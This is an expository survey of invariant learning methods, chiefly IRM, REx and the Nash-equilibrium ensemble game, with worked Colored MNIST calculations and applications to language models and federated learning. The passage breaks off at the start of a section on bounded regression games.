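# Invariant learning as a game or a Pareto choice: Nash-equilibrium IRM and the trade-offs between ERM, IRM and REx

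## Environments, invariant predictors and the three objectives

In invariant learning, developers train a model on data from several sources and try to make it rely only on relationships that hold in all of them, so that it stays accurate on data from a new source. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as past data. Researchers have posed the problem in several ways, all based on the same few definitions. Some treat it as a game between the data sources, and others as a choice between two competing objectives, low average loss and invariance.

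A common example is a classifier that separates cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so a model can reach a low training error by using the background. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning an input feature whose relation to the label changes between sources of data. The example opens *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that most later work in the area responds to.

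A single pooled dataset gives no way to tell a spurious feature from a reliable one. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling data makes this worse. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST shuffled the writers together, which removed the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next. Invariant learning keeps the sources separate and treats each one, with its own distribution of inputs and labels, as an *environment*. An environment might be a country, a year, a measuring instrument or a genre of text.

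Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss on data from that environment. The goal is a predictor with a low worst-case risk over all the environments that could arise:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

The developer has data only from a smaller set of training environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. The in-distribution risk is the expected loss on new data from these environments. Data from any other environment are out-of-distribution (OOD), and any guarantee about a method's performance on them requires an assumption about how they relate to the training environments.

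### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small test problem in which they control the spurious feature exactly. They label MNIST digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flip each label with probability 25%, so even a perfect digit classifier would be right only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green to match the resulting label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

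| Rule for guessing the label | Training, 90% agreement | Training, 80% agreement | Test, 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments but fails badly at test time. A model trained on the pooled data still does poorly at test time if it uses both features, because it learns to follow colour when they disagree. The design needs label noise because without it shape would predict the label perfectly, and a model would gain nothing by using colour. The only sign in the training data that colour is untrustworthy is that its reliability changes from 90% to 80% between environments, while the reliability of shape stays the same.

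*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, with labels of −1 and +1 and a loss of half the squared error. The numbers below use this version because its calculations fit on a page.

### Empirical risk minimisation

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a model. It minimises the average loss over all the training data, ignoring which environment an example came from. With $m$ training environments of equal size, it solves

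$$\min_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f).$$

In the two-bit problem, the ERM solution predicts about 0.89 when shape and colour both point to +1. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, it predicts about −0.31, so colour decides the sign. Its loss is 0.167 in the 90% environment and 0.269 in the 80% environment. Kamath and colleagues report that the loss rises to 0.985 in the test environment. A predictor that uses shape alone, predicting +0.5 or −0.5, has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. The ERM solution does much worse in the test environment than a constant prediction of 0, which has a loss of 0.5.

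### Invariant predictors and the IRM problem

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to find a predictor that relies only on shape, without anyone having to identify colour as the misleading feature. IRM splits the model into a *representation* $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which acts on those features, so the whole model is $w \circ \Phi$. The pair is an *invariant predictor* if the same classifier $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every training environment.

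For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the conditional expectation of the label, so a representation is invariant if the average label at each feature value is the same in every environment where that value occurs. In the two-bit problem, a representation that keeps only colour fails this condition, because the average label for the colour that signals +1 is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. A representation that keeps only shape satisfies it, because the average label for the shape that signals +1 is 0.5 in both.

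Invariance alone is cheap. A representation that discards the whole input also satisfies the condition here, and it is useless. So IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total training loss:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

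This is a two-level problem, since each constraint contains its own minimisation. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, restates the problem unchanged seven years later in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). He calls it non-convex and computationally hard, and concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited.

A regression example from the 2019 paper shows how the constraint relates to causation. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Then $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. Let $\sigma^2$ be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing $Y$ on both inputs gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regressing on $X_1$ alone gives a weight of 1 in both.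 This invariant regression is the causal one, and its predictions stay accurate under any later intervention on $X_2$, which would make the regressions that use $X_2$ inaccurate.

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments, provided that the training environments are varied enough and number more than $d - r + d/r$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation. With ten inputs, this requires more than 19 environments at rank 1 and more than 7 at rank 5. They could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear models, though two environments were enough in their Colored MNIST experiment. Variety matters more than number because, as the recent theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a spurious feature can also look invariant if the environments do not vary the right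 nuisance factor. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, IRM could not have identified it as spurious.

### From IRM to IRMv1

Gradient descent can't handle the two-level problem directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues derived a practical version, IRMv1. They replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. For a linear $w$, they measure how much $w$ violates the equations that define the environment's least-squares solution, which amounts to checking whether the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero. This penalty is smooth, unlike the more obvious choice, the squared distance between $w$ and the least-squares solution. In the regression example, as the representation shrinks its $X_2$ component towards zero, the least-squares weight on that component grows ever larger, and the distance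 penalty jumps at exactly the representation they want to find.

One loophole remains. Multiplying $\Phi$ by a small number and dividing $w$ by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but drives the penalty towards zero. To close it, they fix $w$. For linear predictors they show that a single number is enough, and they choose 1. The representation now outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ survives only as a dummy scale factor whose gradient the penalty inspects:

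$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *penalty weight*. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM.

In the two-bit problem, the gradient for the ERM solution is −0.042 in the 90% environment and +0.042 in the 80% environment. Scaling all predictions up a little would therefore lower the loss in the first, and scaling them down would lower it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM produces this solution. Squaring the gradients before adding them prevents the cancellation. For the shape-only predictor, both gradients are zero.

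Kamath and colleagues make clear which two steps are relaxations, meaning steps that loosen the original problem:

- **Restricting the classifier.** IRM lets $w$ be any function, while IRMv1 checks only scalar multiples. Every truly invariant predictor still passes the weaker check, but some predictors that are not invariant pass as well.
- **Softening the constraint.** IRM requires optimality in every environment. IRMv1 accepts some violation at a price set by $\lambda$.

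Fixing the scalar at 1 loses no further generality, since $\Phi$ can absorb any other scale. The restriction to a scalar is also harmless on Colored MNIST, but on closely related problems IRMv1 can learn a worse predictor than ERM.

### Robust optimisation and risk extrapolation

There is an older way to use separate environments: prepare for the worst mixture of them. An adversary picks non-negative weights $q_e$ that sum to 1, and the model minimises the weighted loss under the worst such choice. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, study this under the name group distributionally robust optimisation. The weighted loss is linear in the weights, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on one environment:

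$$\max_{q_e \ge 0,\ \sum_e q_e = 1}\ \sum_e q_e R^e(f) = \max_e R^e(f).$$

Robust optimisation achieves little on Colored MNIST. In any ordinary mixture of the training environments, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, and even at 80% it predicts the label better than shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, a robust solution is a stationary point of some non-negatively weighted sum of the training losses, so it amounts to reweighted ERM. The method does better when the spurious feature is already known. Sagawa and colleagues split bird photographs by both species type and background, so that waterbirds on land formed a separate group. The worst-case group then contained precisely the examples on which relying on the background fails.

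Risk extrapolation (REx) enlarges the adversary's options. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, let the weights go below zero, down to a bound $q_{\min}$, while they still sum to 1. The resulting objective, minimax REx, has a closed form:

$$\max_{q_e \ge q_{\min},\ \sum_e q_e = 1}\ \sum_e q_e R^e(f) = (1 - m\,q_{\min}) \max_e R^e(f) + q_{\min} \sum_e R^e(f).$$

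This is ordinary robust optimisation when $q_{\min} = 0$. A negative bound lets the adversary exaggerate any difference between the training environments.

In Colored MNIST, weighting the 80% environment by 8 and the 90% environment by −7 gives an agreement between colour and label of 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, which matches the test environment exactly. With an adversary that has $q_{\min} = -7$, the ERM solution would therefore incur its test loss of 0.985 during training, whereas the shape-only predictor's loss would stay at 0.375 under any weights. Beyond weights of 9 and −8, the mixture no longer corresponds to possible data because the agreement rate would be negative. Krueger and colleagues accept that some of their mixtures assign negative probabilities.

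As $q_{\min}$ falls towards minus infinity, the only way to keep the worst case finite is to make all the training losses equal. That suggests a simpler objective, V-REx, which penalises their variance:

$$\min_f\ \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\{R^e(f) : e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}\}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the penalty weight, and $\beta = 0$ gives ERM. With two environments, minimax REx is ERM plus a multiple of the absolute difference between the two losses, and V-REx uses the squared difference. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and suggest that this is because its gradients are smoother.

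Equalising losses can require a model to get worse on its best environment, as happens on Colored MNIST. In the REx experiments, a penalty weight of $\beta = 100$ gave the lowest worst-case training loss, so robust optimisation would select that value. Higher values raised the training losses but gave steadier results across environments, as the model came to rely on shape.

IRM and REx have different aims and can favour different predictors, as the regression example shows. The causal predictor, which uses $X_1$ alone, has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the noise in $Y$ itself differs. REx penalises that gap. Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ gives a squared error of 1 in both environments, so requiring strictly equal losses selects the effect and drops the cause. Krueger and colleagues themselves report that REx does poorly when some environments are inherently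 noisier. IRM adds nothing to ERM when only the mix of inputs changes between environments and the relation of label to input does not, because the unmodified input already satisfies the IRM constraint. In that case, REx still pushes the model to do equally well on each mix.

### Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality

Two ideas from outside machine learning supply the language for the disputes that follow. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player in a game, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If $L_i$ is the loss of player $i$, $s_i^*$ its choice and $s_{-i}^*$ the choices of everyone else, the condition is

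$$L_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \le L_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every alternative } s_i \text{ and every player } i.$$

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each loses 1 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose A loses 3 and the player who chose B loses 0. Both choosing B is the only equilibrium, because switching from B to A raises a player's loss from 0 to 1 if the other chooses A, and from 2 to 3 if the other chooses B.

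When there are several objectives, one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no other solution dominates it, and the objective values of all such solutions make up the *Pareto front*. In the two-bit problem, the average training loss and summed IRMv1 penalty are (0.218, 0.0036) for the ERM solution, (0.375, 0) for the shape-only predictor and (0.5, 0) for the constant answer. The shape-only predictor dominates the constant answer. The ERM solution and the shape-only predictor do not dominate each other, and both are Pareto optimal.

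An equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. In the A-or-B game, both players would be better off at A, but neither can move the game there alone.

### Who sets the balance

Which predictor scores better depends heavily on the penalty weight. The shape-only predictor removes a tiny penalty but has a much higher training loss than the ERM solution, so its IRMv1 score is better only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 87. For V-REx, $\beta$ must exceed about 120. Neither predictor is the exact minimiser at a finite positive weight, but the comparison shows the scale of weight needed, which the training data do not reveal. Someone who stopped at 10 would conclude that the penalty does nothing. Too large a weight can suppress useful features along with spurious ones. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty in text classification, where $\lambda$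 needed careful calibration because some shortcuts, such as actors' names, carry real meaning.

The weight that balances fit against invariance is usually chosen by trying many values and keeping the best, which requires some way of recognising the best without data from the test environment. Three papers replace this hand-tuning in different ways. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) remove the weight, giving each environment its own classifier and looking for a Nash equilibrium among them. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) keep the penalties but treat them as separate objectives, and the optimiser adjusts the weights as it moves towards a point on the Pareto front. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) has an adversary set the weight.

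## The view that invariance is a Nash equilibrium among environments

The IRM constraint is hard to work with because a single classifier has to be optimal in every environment. Ahuja and colleagues restate it in a form that looks less strict. Each environment gets its own classifier, and the model predicts with their average. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of classifiers in which changing any one environment's classifier alone would not lower that environment's loss. They prove that, under mild conditions, this restatement has the same solutions as the original. Treating the environments as players is only a computational device, since one developer holds all the data and computes every move.

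### The ensemble game

Suppose there are $m$ training environments and the developer has chosen a representation $\Phi$. Environment $e$ controls a classifier $w^e$ from some class $\mathcal{H}_w$, and the ensemble classifier is the average

$$w^{\text{av}}(z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{q=1}^{m} w^q(z).$$

In a classification task the outputs are scores, and a softmax turns the averaged scores into probabilities. The payoff of environment $e$ is minus its own loss under the ensemble, $u_e = -R^e(w^{\text{av}} \circ \Phi)$. The classifiers form a Nash equilibrium if, for every $e$,

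$$w^e \in \arg\min_{\bar w \in \mathcal{H}_w} R^e\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\Big[\bar w + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\right).$$

Each representation defines a different game. The full problem, as in IRM, is to find the solution with the lowest total training loss.

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, for example, suppose the representation keeps only colour, coded as −1 or +1, and each environment's classifier multiplies that code by a number. The loss in the 90% environment is lowest when the two numbers average 0.8, and the loss in the 80% environment is lowest when they average 0.6. The average can't be both, so this game has no equilibrium. If both numbers start at zero and the environments take turns playing their best replies, the 90% environment plays 1.6, the 80% environment plays −0.4, and the next moves are 2.0 and −0.8. The gap between the numbers grows without limit, while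 their average alternates between 0.8 and 0.6.

If the representation keeps only shape, both losses are lowest when the average is 0.5. Every pair that sums to 1 is then an equilibrium, even 3 and −2, so only the average is meaningful.

### Why equilibria and invariant predictors coincide

Theorem 1 of Ahuja and colleagues holds for any finite number of environments and any representation. Its one assumption, which they call affine closure, is that $\mathcal{H}_w$ contains all sums and multiples of its functions. The proof has two parts, both by contradiction.

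**Every invariant predictor is an equilibrium.** Let $w$ be optimal on top of $\Phi$ in every environment, and write it as the average of any $w^1, \dots, w^m$ in the class. Setting them all equal to $w$ is one way. Suppose environment $e$ could lower its loss by switching to some $\bar w$. The new ensemble would be

$$w' = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\bar w + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big],$$

which belongs to $\mathcal{H}_w$ by affine closure. It would have a lower loss than $w$ in environment $e$, which contradicts the optimality of $w$ there.

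**Every equilibrium gives an invariant predictor.** Let $w^1, \dots, w^m$ be an equilibrium, and suppose that in some environment $e$ another classifier $w'$ in the class has a lower loss than the average $w^{\text{av}}$. Environment $e$ could then switch to

$$\tilde w^e = m\,w' - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q,$$

which also belongs to $\mathcal{H}_w$ by affine closure. Averaging it with the other classifiers gives exactly $w'$. Environment $e$ would have lowered its loss by changing its own classifier alone, which contradicts the equilibrium.

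The key step in the second half is that a player can subtract the other players' contributions, whatever they are, and impose any classifier in the class on the whole ensemble. A player can therefore improve its result unless the ensemble is already the best classifier in the class for that player's data. At an equilibrium no player can improve, so the ensemble is the best classifier for every player's data at once, which is the definition of an invariant predictor.

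Both halves would fail without affine closure, because the classifier a player needs might lie outside the class. Linear classifiers satisfy the assumption, as do kernel methods and boosted ensembles with any number of components. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, since the sum of two networks usually needs a larger network. Ahuja and colleagues extend the theorem to ReLU networks of arbitrary depth by arguing that these networks can approximate the function used in the proof as closely as desired, and that with a loss like cross-entropy, a small change in scores makes only a small change in risk. Networks trained in practice have a fixed size, so for them the theorem is at best a good approximation.

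Because the theorem equates the two sets, whatever holds for invariant predictors also holds for the game's equilibria. The guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models carries over, and it still requires many varied environments. The weaknesses carry over too. A constant predictor can be an equilibrium, and so can an ensemble that uses colour, if colour is equally reliable in all the training environments.

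### When the representation can stay fixed

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the developer can skip the search for a representation and play the game on the raw input. The representations must be invertible, so that the features determine the input exactly. They must also be differentiable and never stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. The classifiers can be any functions whose $p$-th power has a finite integral. If at least one invariant predictor of this kind exists, the equilibria on the raw input are exactly the invariant predictors that all such representations yield.

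For any classifier $w'$ on the raw input, the classifier $w' \circ \Phi^{-1}$ on the features makes the same predictions, and the limit on stretching keeps it within the permitted class. Any predictor achievable on the raw input is therefore achievable on the features, and vice versa, so a predictor that is optimal in one setting is optimal in the other.

Requiring an invariant predictor to exist is a much stronger condition than it looks. Lopez-Paz points out that, with cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, the IRM constraint reduces to the label being independent of the environment given the features. An invertible representation can't discard colour or anything else, so the label must be independent of the environment given the whole input, including its spurious parts.

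Colored MNIST violates this condition. In the two-bit version, when shape and colour both point to +1, the average label is 0.93 in the 90% environment and 0.85 in the 80% environment. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, the averages are −0.50 and −0.14. No function of the raw input is optimal in both environments, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Theorem 1 implies that the raw-input game with unrestricted classifiers has no equilibrium.

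Where the condition does hold, the best prediction for each input is the same in every environment, so IRM offers little advantage over ERM. Theorem 2 therefore gives weak support for playing the game on raw inputs in the problems that motivated invariant learning.

Ahuja and colleagues also argue that the raw-input game can recover a predictor based only on the causes of the label. In their example, the label is a function $g$ of its causes plus noise $\varepsilon$, where the noise has mean zero and is independent of those causes. Their proof compares $g$ with a rival predictor $\bar g$ by expanding the rival's squared error:

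$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - \bar g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g - \bar g)^2] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(g - \bar g)\,\varepsilon].$$

They set the last term to zero. But the rival may use every input, so this step requires the noise to have mean zero given all the inputs. That fails when one of the inputs is an effect of the label, because such an input carries information about the noise. In the regression example from the 2019 IRM paper, $X_2$ is such an effect. Adding it to the regression lowers the squared error in the first environment from 10 to about 0.91, so on the raw input the causal regression is far from optimal and can't be an equilibrium.

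### When an equilibrium exists

The colour-only game shows that an equilibrium may not exist. Theorem 3 guarantees one for linear classifiers whose weights lie in a closed, bounded and convex set with a non-empty interior, if the loss is convex and continuous in the weights. Squared error and binary cross-entropy both meet these conditions on the loss. The proof applies a classic existence theorem for games in which each player's payoff is concave in its own action. The proof does not restrict the representation.

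A bounded set of weights is not closed under addition, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly, and the equilibrium may not be invariant. Suppose each number in the colour-only game must lie between −2 and 2. The pair 2 and −0.8 is then an equilibrium, with an average of 0.6. The 90% environment would have a lower loss if its number were 2.4 instead of 2, but 2.4 is outside the allowed range.

Theorem 3 adds a condition that rules this out. If every player's weights lie strictly inside the set, the equilibrium is an invariant predictor among all linear models. Each player can then move a little in any direction, but no small move lowers its loss, so its weights are a local minimum. For a convex loss, a local minimum is also a global one, so the player would gain nothing even without the bound. The same classifiers are therefore an equilibrium of the unbounded linear game, to which Theorem 1 applies.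 *Linear Regression Games* (2020) discusses a different use for equilibria on the boundary.

For neural networks with bounded weights, Ahuja and colleagues prove only that a mixed equilibrium exists, in which each environment draws its network from a probability distribution. They don't prove any link between mixed equilibria and invariance.

### How training works

Ahuja and colleagues look for an equilibrium by best-response training, using a single gradient step for each turn in place of a full minimisation. The simpler version, F-IRM, keeps the representation fixed, usually at the raw input:

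1. Create one neural network per environment, each mapping the input to class scores.
2. Take a batch of data from one environment, average the scores of all the networks, and compute the loss of that averaged prediction.
3. Use the loss to update that environment's network, leaving the others alone.
4. Do the same for each remaining environment, then recompute the average.
5. Repeat until the run meets a stopping rule.

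V-IRM also learns the representation $\Phi$. Before every $K$ rounds of turns, it freezes the classifiers and takes one gradient step on $\Phi$ to reduce the sum of the environments' losses.

The networks share one prediction, so a given image would produce the same error signal at each network's output. They come to differ because each trains only on images from its own environment. In Colored MNIST, this pushes the network from the 90% environment to rely more on colour and the other network to offset that reliance.

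The step on $\Phi$ in V-IRM is an ordinary ERM step. The stated goal is to find the representation whose equilibrium has the lowest loss, but the gradient leaves out how the equilibrium changes with $\Phi$. Any pressure towards invariance must therefore come from updating the classifiers in turn.

Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that no known method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium, pure or mixed, in continuous games like this one. They chose best-response training because it is simple and popular. Accuracy oscillated in their runs, as it does in the colour-only example, so the result depends on when training stops.

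### What the game gains over IRMv1

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would lower the loss. In the game, each environment can deviate to any classifier in the class, including nonlinear ones. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes the game as closer to the original IRM problem for this reason.

The game also has no penalty weight to tune, but the developer still has to choose $K$, the learning rates and a stopping threshold by hand. Ahuja and colleagues set the threshold by looking at the accuracy curve. Their results varied much less between runs than IRM's. On a clothing dataset with patches of noise as the spurious feature, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 2.0 percentage points for F-IRM and 10.9 for IRM.

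Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, question whether the game learns an invariant predictor, since it returns a separate classifier for each environment. Theorem 1 guarantees that the average of these classifiers is invariant at an exact equilibrium, even if the individual classifiers are not, but the guarantee does not extend to solutions away from equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 19 versions of Colored MNIST in which colour agreed with the label between 5% and 95% of the time. A truly invariant predictor would be about equally accurate on all of them. With full-batch training, the gap between best and worst accuracy was 8.8 points for the game and 3.4 for IRMv1. Smaller batches cut the gaps to 1.7 points for the game and 2.0 for IRMv1, so the game's large gap came from full-batch training and not from the game itself.

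Their alternative, BLOC-IRM, trains each environment's classifier on that environment's loss alone and then averages the classifiers. The average was rarely optimal in the individual environments, so they added a penalty on the gradient of its loss in each one. This gives a single classifier, but it brings back the penalty weight. It is also no longer a game, because each environment's loss does not depend on the others' choices.

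### Language models

The most developed application is *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021), which continued training DistilBERT and RoBERTa, two small pretrained models that learn by filling in missing words. The body of the model serves as the shared representation, and each environment has its own output layer, or head. The model averages the scores of all the heads before predicting a word. Batches of text come from each environment in turn, and each batch updates the body and that environment's head. V-IRM updates the representation only periodically, but Peyrard and colleagues found training more stable when they updated it with every batch.

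They compared this with ERM and with two stripped-down versions. One has a head per environment but doesn't average them, as in multi-task learning. The other averages the heads but updates all of them on every batch, so the environments no longer compete.

One experiment tested robustness to noise with 120,000 Wikipedia articles, split equally between an environment of clean text and an environment of pages with their HTML code. The test used only clean text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct words. DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.71 with ERM and 4.43 with the game, and RoBERTa's was 3.93 with ERM and 3.66 with the game. Both stripped-down versions scored between ERM and the game.

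In another experiment, Peyrard and colleagues tried to remove gender bias. They left part of a text collection unchanged and swapped the gendered words in the rest, then measured how strongly the model preferred "he" or "she" where the sentence gave no clue. ERM removed the bias well only when the two parts were about equal in size. The game matched that result with a swapped part one-tenth the size of the unchanged part. Some of this benefit may come simply from rebalancing the data, since taking turns gives a small environment as many batches as a large one. ERM with equal sampling from the two parts would be a natural control.

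For a less artificial test, they trained on 11 of the 20 text domains in a large collection called the Pile and tested on the other 9. The DistilBERT results were:

| Training method | Perplexity, training domains | Perplexity, unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.02 | 31.52 |
| Separate heads, no averaging | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| Averaged heads, no competition | 22.31 | 32.80 |
| Ensemble game | 20.25 | 30.32 |

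The game achieved the lowest perplexity on both the training and unseen domains, but the reduction was 22% on the training domains and only 4% on the unseen ones. If the benefit came from discarding features that fail in new domains, the larger gain should appear in the unseen domains. This looks more like a general improvement in fit. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose only from 72.12 to 72.45.

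Peyrard and colleagues also pooled 1,320 results per method to estimate how often one method would beat another under matched settings. The game had a 74% chance of beating ERM and a 63% chance of beating the averaged heads without competition. The averaged heads had a 72% chance of beating ERM, so much of the game's advantage seems to come from averaging and less from competition. Peyrard and colleagues cite the original game paper as showing that such training converges to a classifier optimal in every environment, but that paper's theorems describe equilibria and do not show that training reaches one.

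They stress that the choice of environments determines which correlations the method treats as spurious, but they do not say how to choose environments for a given task. They also warn that much larger language models might behave differently.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or institutions, called clients, train a model together without sharing their data, and a central server combines their updates. The usual algorithm, FedAvg, averages the clients' model weights and in effect performs ERM. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) argue in *FL Games* that the ensemble game suits this setting because each client can act as an environment. Their example is a group of hospitals that have different mammography equipment and patient populations, while the signs of disease stay the same. Each hospital would train a classifier on its own data, and the server would coordinate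 the shared representation.

They identify three obstacles and change the training procedure to deal with each:

- **Turn-taking.** Clients have to wait for one another, so training slows as their number grows. Gupta and colleagues let all clients update at once. In tests with 2 to 10 clients, the number of communication rounds rose sharply under turn-taking but not under parallel updates.
- **Oscillation.** Each client keeps a store of the others' recent classifiers and responds to their average as well as to the current ones. With a store of five, large swings came about every 50 rounds instead of at every step.
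- **Slow learning of the representation.** Clients compute the gradient for $\Phi$ over all their data instead of a small batch, so that each round of communication achieves more.

A workshop version from later that year, *FL Games* (Gupta, Havaei and colleagues, 2022), compares the method with more federated baselines, including FedBN, the strongest of them on most datasets. The table gives mean accuracies over five runs for the variant of the method with a learned representation and parallel updates. A perfect invariant predictor would score 75% in both training and testing.

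| Dataset | FedAvg, test | FedBN, test | FL Games, training | FL Games, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.5% | 47.2% | 52.9% | 68.3% |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 13.3% | 41.2% | 66.3% | 69.9% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 25.2% | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| Colored dSprites | 22.6% | 25.2% | 53.6% | 65.9% |

The gains over FedAvg are large, but the Colored MNIST row shows that the learned predictor is not invariant, because its accuracy is 15 points higher in the test environment than in training. It has learned to treat a colour as evidence against the label that colour usually accompanies in training. This helps in the test environment because the correlation is reversed there.

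Two other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the equilibrium itself generalises. In the earlier version, Gupta and colleagues let each client take more training steps before communicating, which brings its update closer to an exact best response. Test accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. When each client used all its data for every update, training converged smoothly, but to a less accurate model than the usual oscillating procedure produced.

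Bou Chaaya, Samarakoon and Bennis (2023), in *Federated Learning Games for Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces via Causal Representations*, saw a similar decline in a different task. They simulated panels of small reflectors that steer radio signals, with a model choosing between two settings for each panel. They trained on two environments, which differed in panel design and receiver position, and tested on a third. FedAvg's accuracy fell from 90% in the training environments to 68% in the new one. The game with a learned representation fell from 90% to 80%, and a version that used hand-picked distances and angles instead fell from 87% to 85%. With 15 local updates between rounds, the learned version lost about 8% of its accuracy, which Bou Chaaya and colleagues attribute to overfitting and to clients ignoring one another's moves.

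Their task differs from Colored MNIST because the channel measurements fully determine which setting is best, so the correct answer for a given input is the same in every environment. An invariant predictor on the raw input therefore exists, and FedAvg's failure must come from limited data or an imperfect model. The experiment supports the game as a practical training method more than it supports the theory that motivated it.

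### Uses since 2025

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) also uses the equilibrium idea, but to explain individual predictions rather than to train classifiers. Several recent papers on related problems use other methods. Grunenwald and colleagues apply the IRMv1 penalty to a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. *RMBRec* (2026), on recommender systems, compares three invariance penalties and adopts the REx version, which performed best overall. In federated learning, *FedSDWC* (2025) models a weak causal link between stable and variable features and combines the two, whereas the game would try to keep only the stable ones.

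*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) keeps some of the game-theoretic language but changes the players to a representation and an adversary. In its "semi-Nash" solution, the representation minimises the highest value of a shared objective that the adversary can achieve, and the adversary maximises that objective given the representation. Such a solution exists whenever the objective is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. Existence is much easier to prove than for the ensemble game because the proof only requires that the worst case has a minimum, and environments with conflicting losses no longer have to agree on one classifier.

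## Bounded games, whose equilibria are cautious but not invariant

Limiting the size of the weights in the ensemble game guarantees an equilibrium, but the resulting predictor may not be invariant if a player's weights reach the limit. Ahuja and colleagues treated such equilibria as cases to rule out. In a follow-up, *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar studied them, giving up exact invariance and asking whether the bounded equilibrium still beats ERM in linear regression. They wanted a method that provably converges, because the IRMv1 penalty is non-convex even for linear models and training on it can end at a poor solution.

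### Adding a bound

The representation stays fixed at the raw input. Two environments each choose a vector of weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the model predicts with their sum. (The original game uses the average, which only changes the scale.) The loss of environment $e$ is

$$R_e(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - (w_1 + w_2)^\top X)^2\big].$$

Let $w_e^*$ be the least-squares solution for environment $e$, meaning the weights with the lowest squared error on that environment alone. If weights can be any size, an equilibrium exists only if $w_1^* = w_2^*$, for the same reason that the colour-only game has none. ERM would then find the same solution, so the unbounded game would be unnecessary.

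The bounded game requires every individual weight to lie between $-W$ and $W$. An equilibrium then always exists, by the theorem on concave games that Ahuja and colleagues used.

### The equilibrium formula

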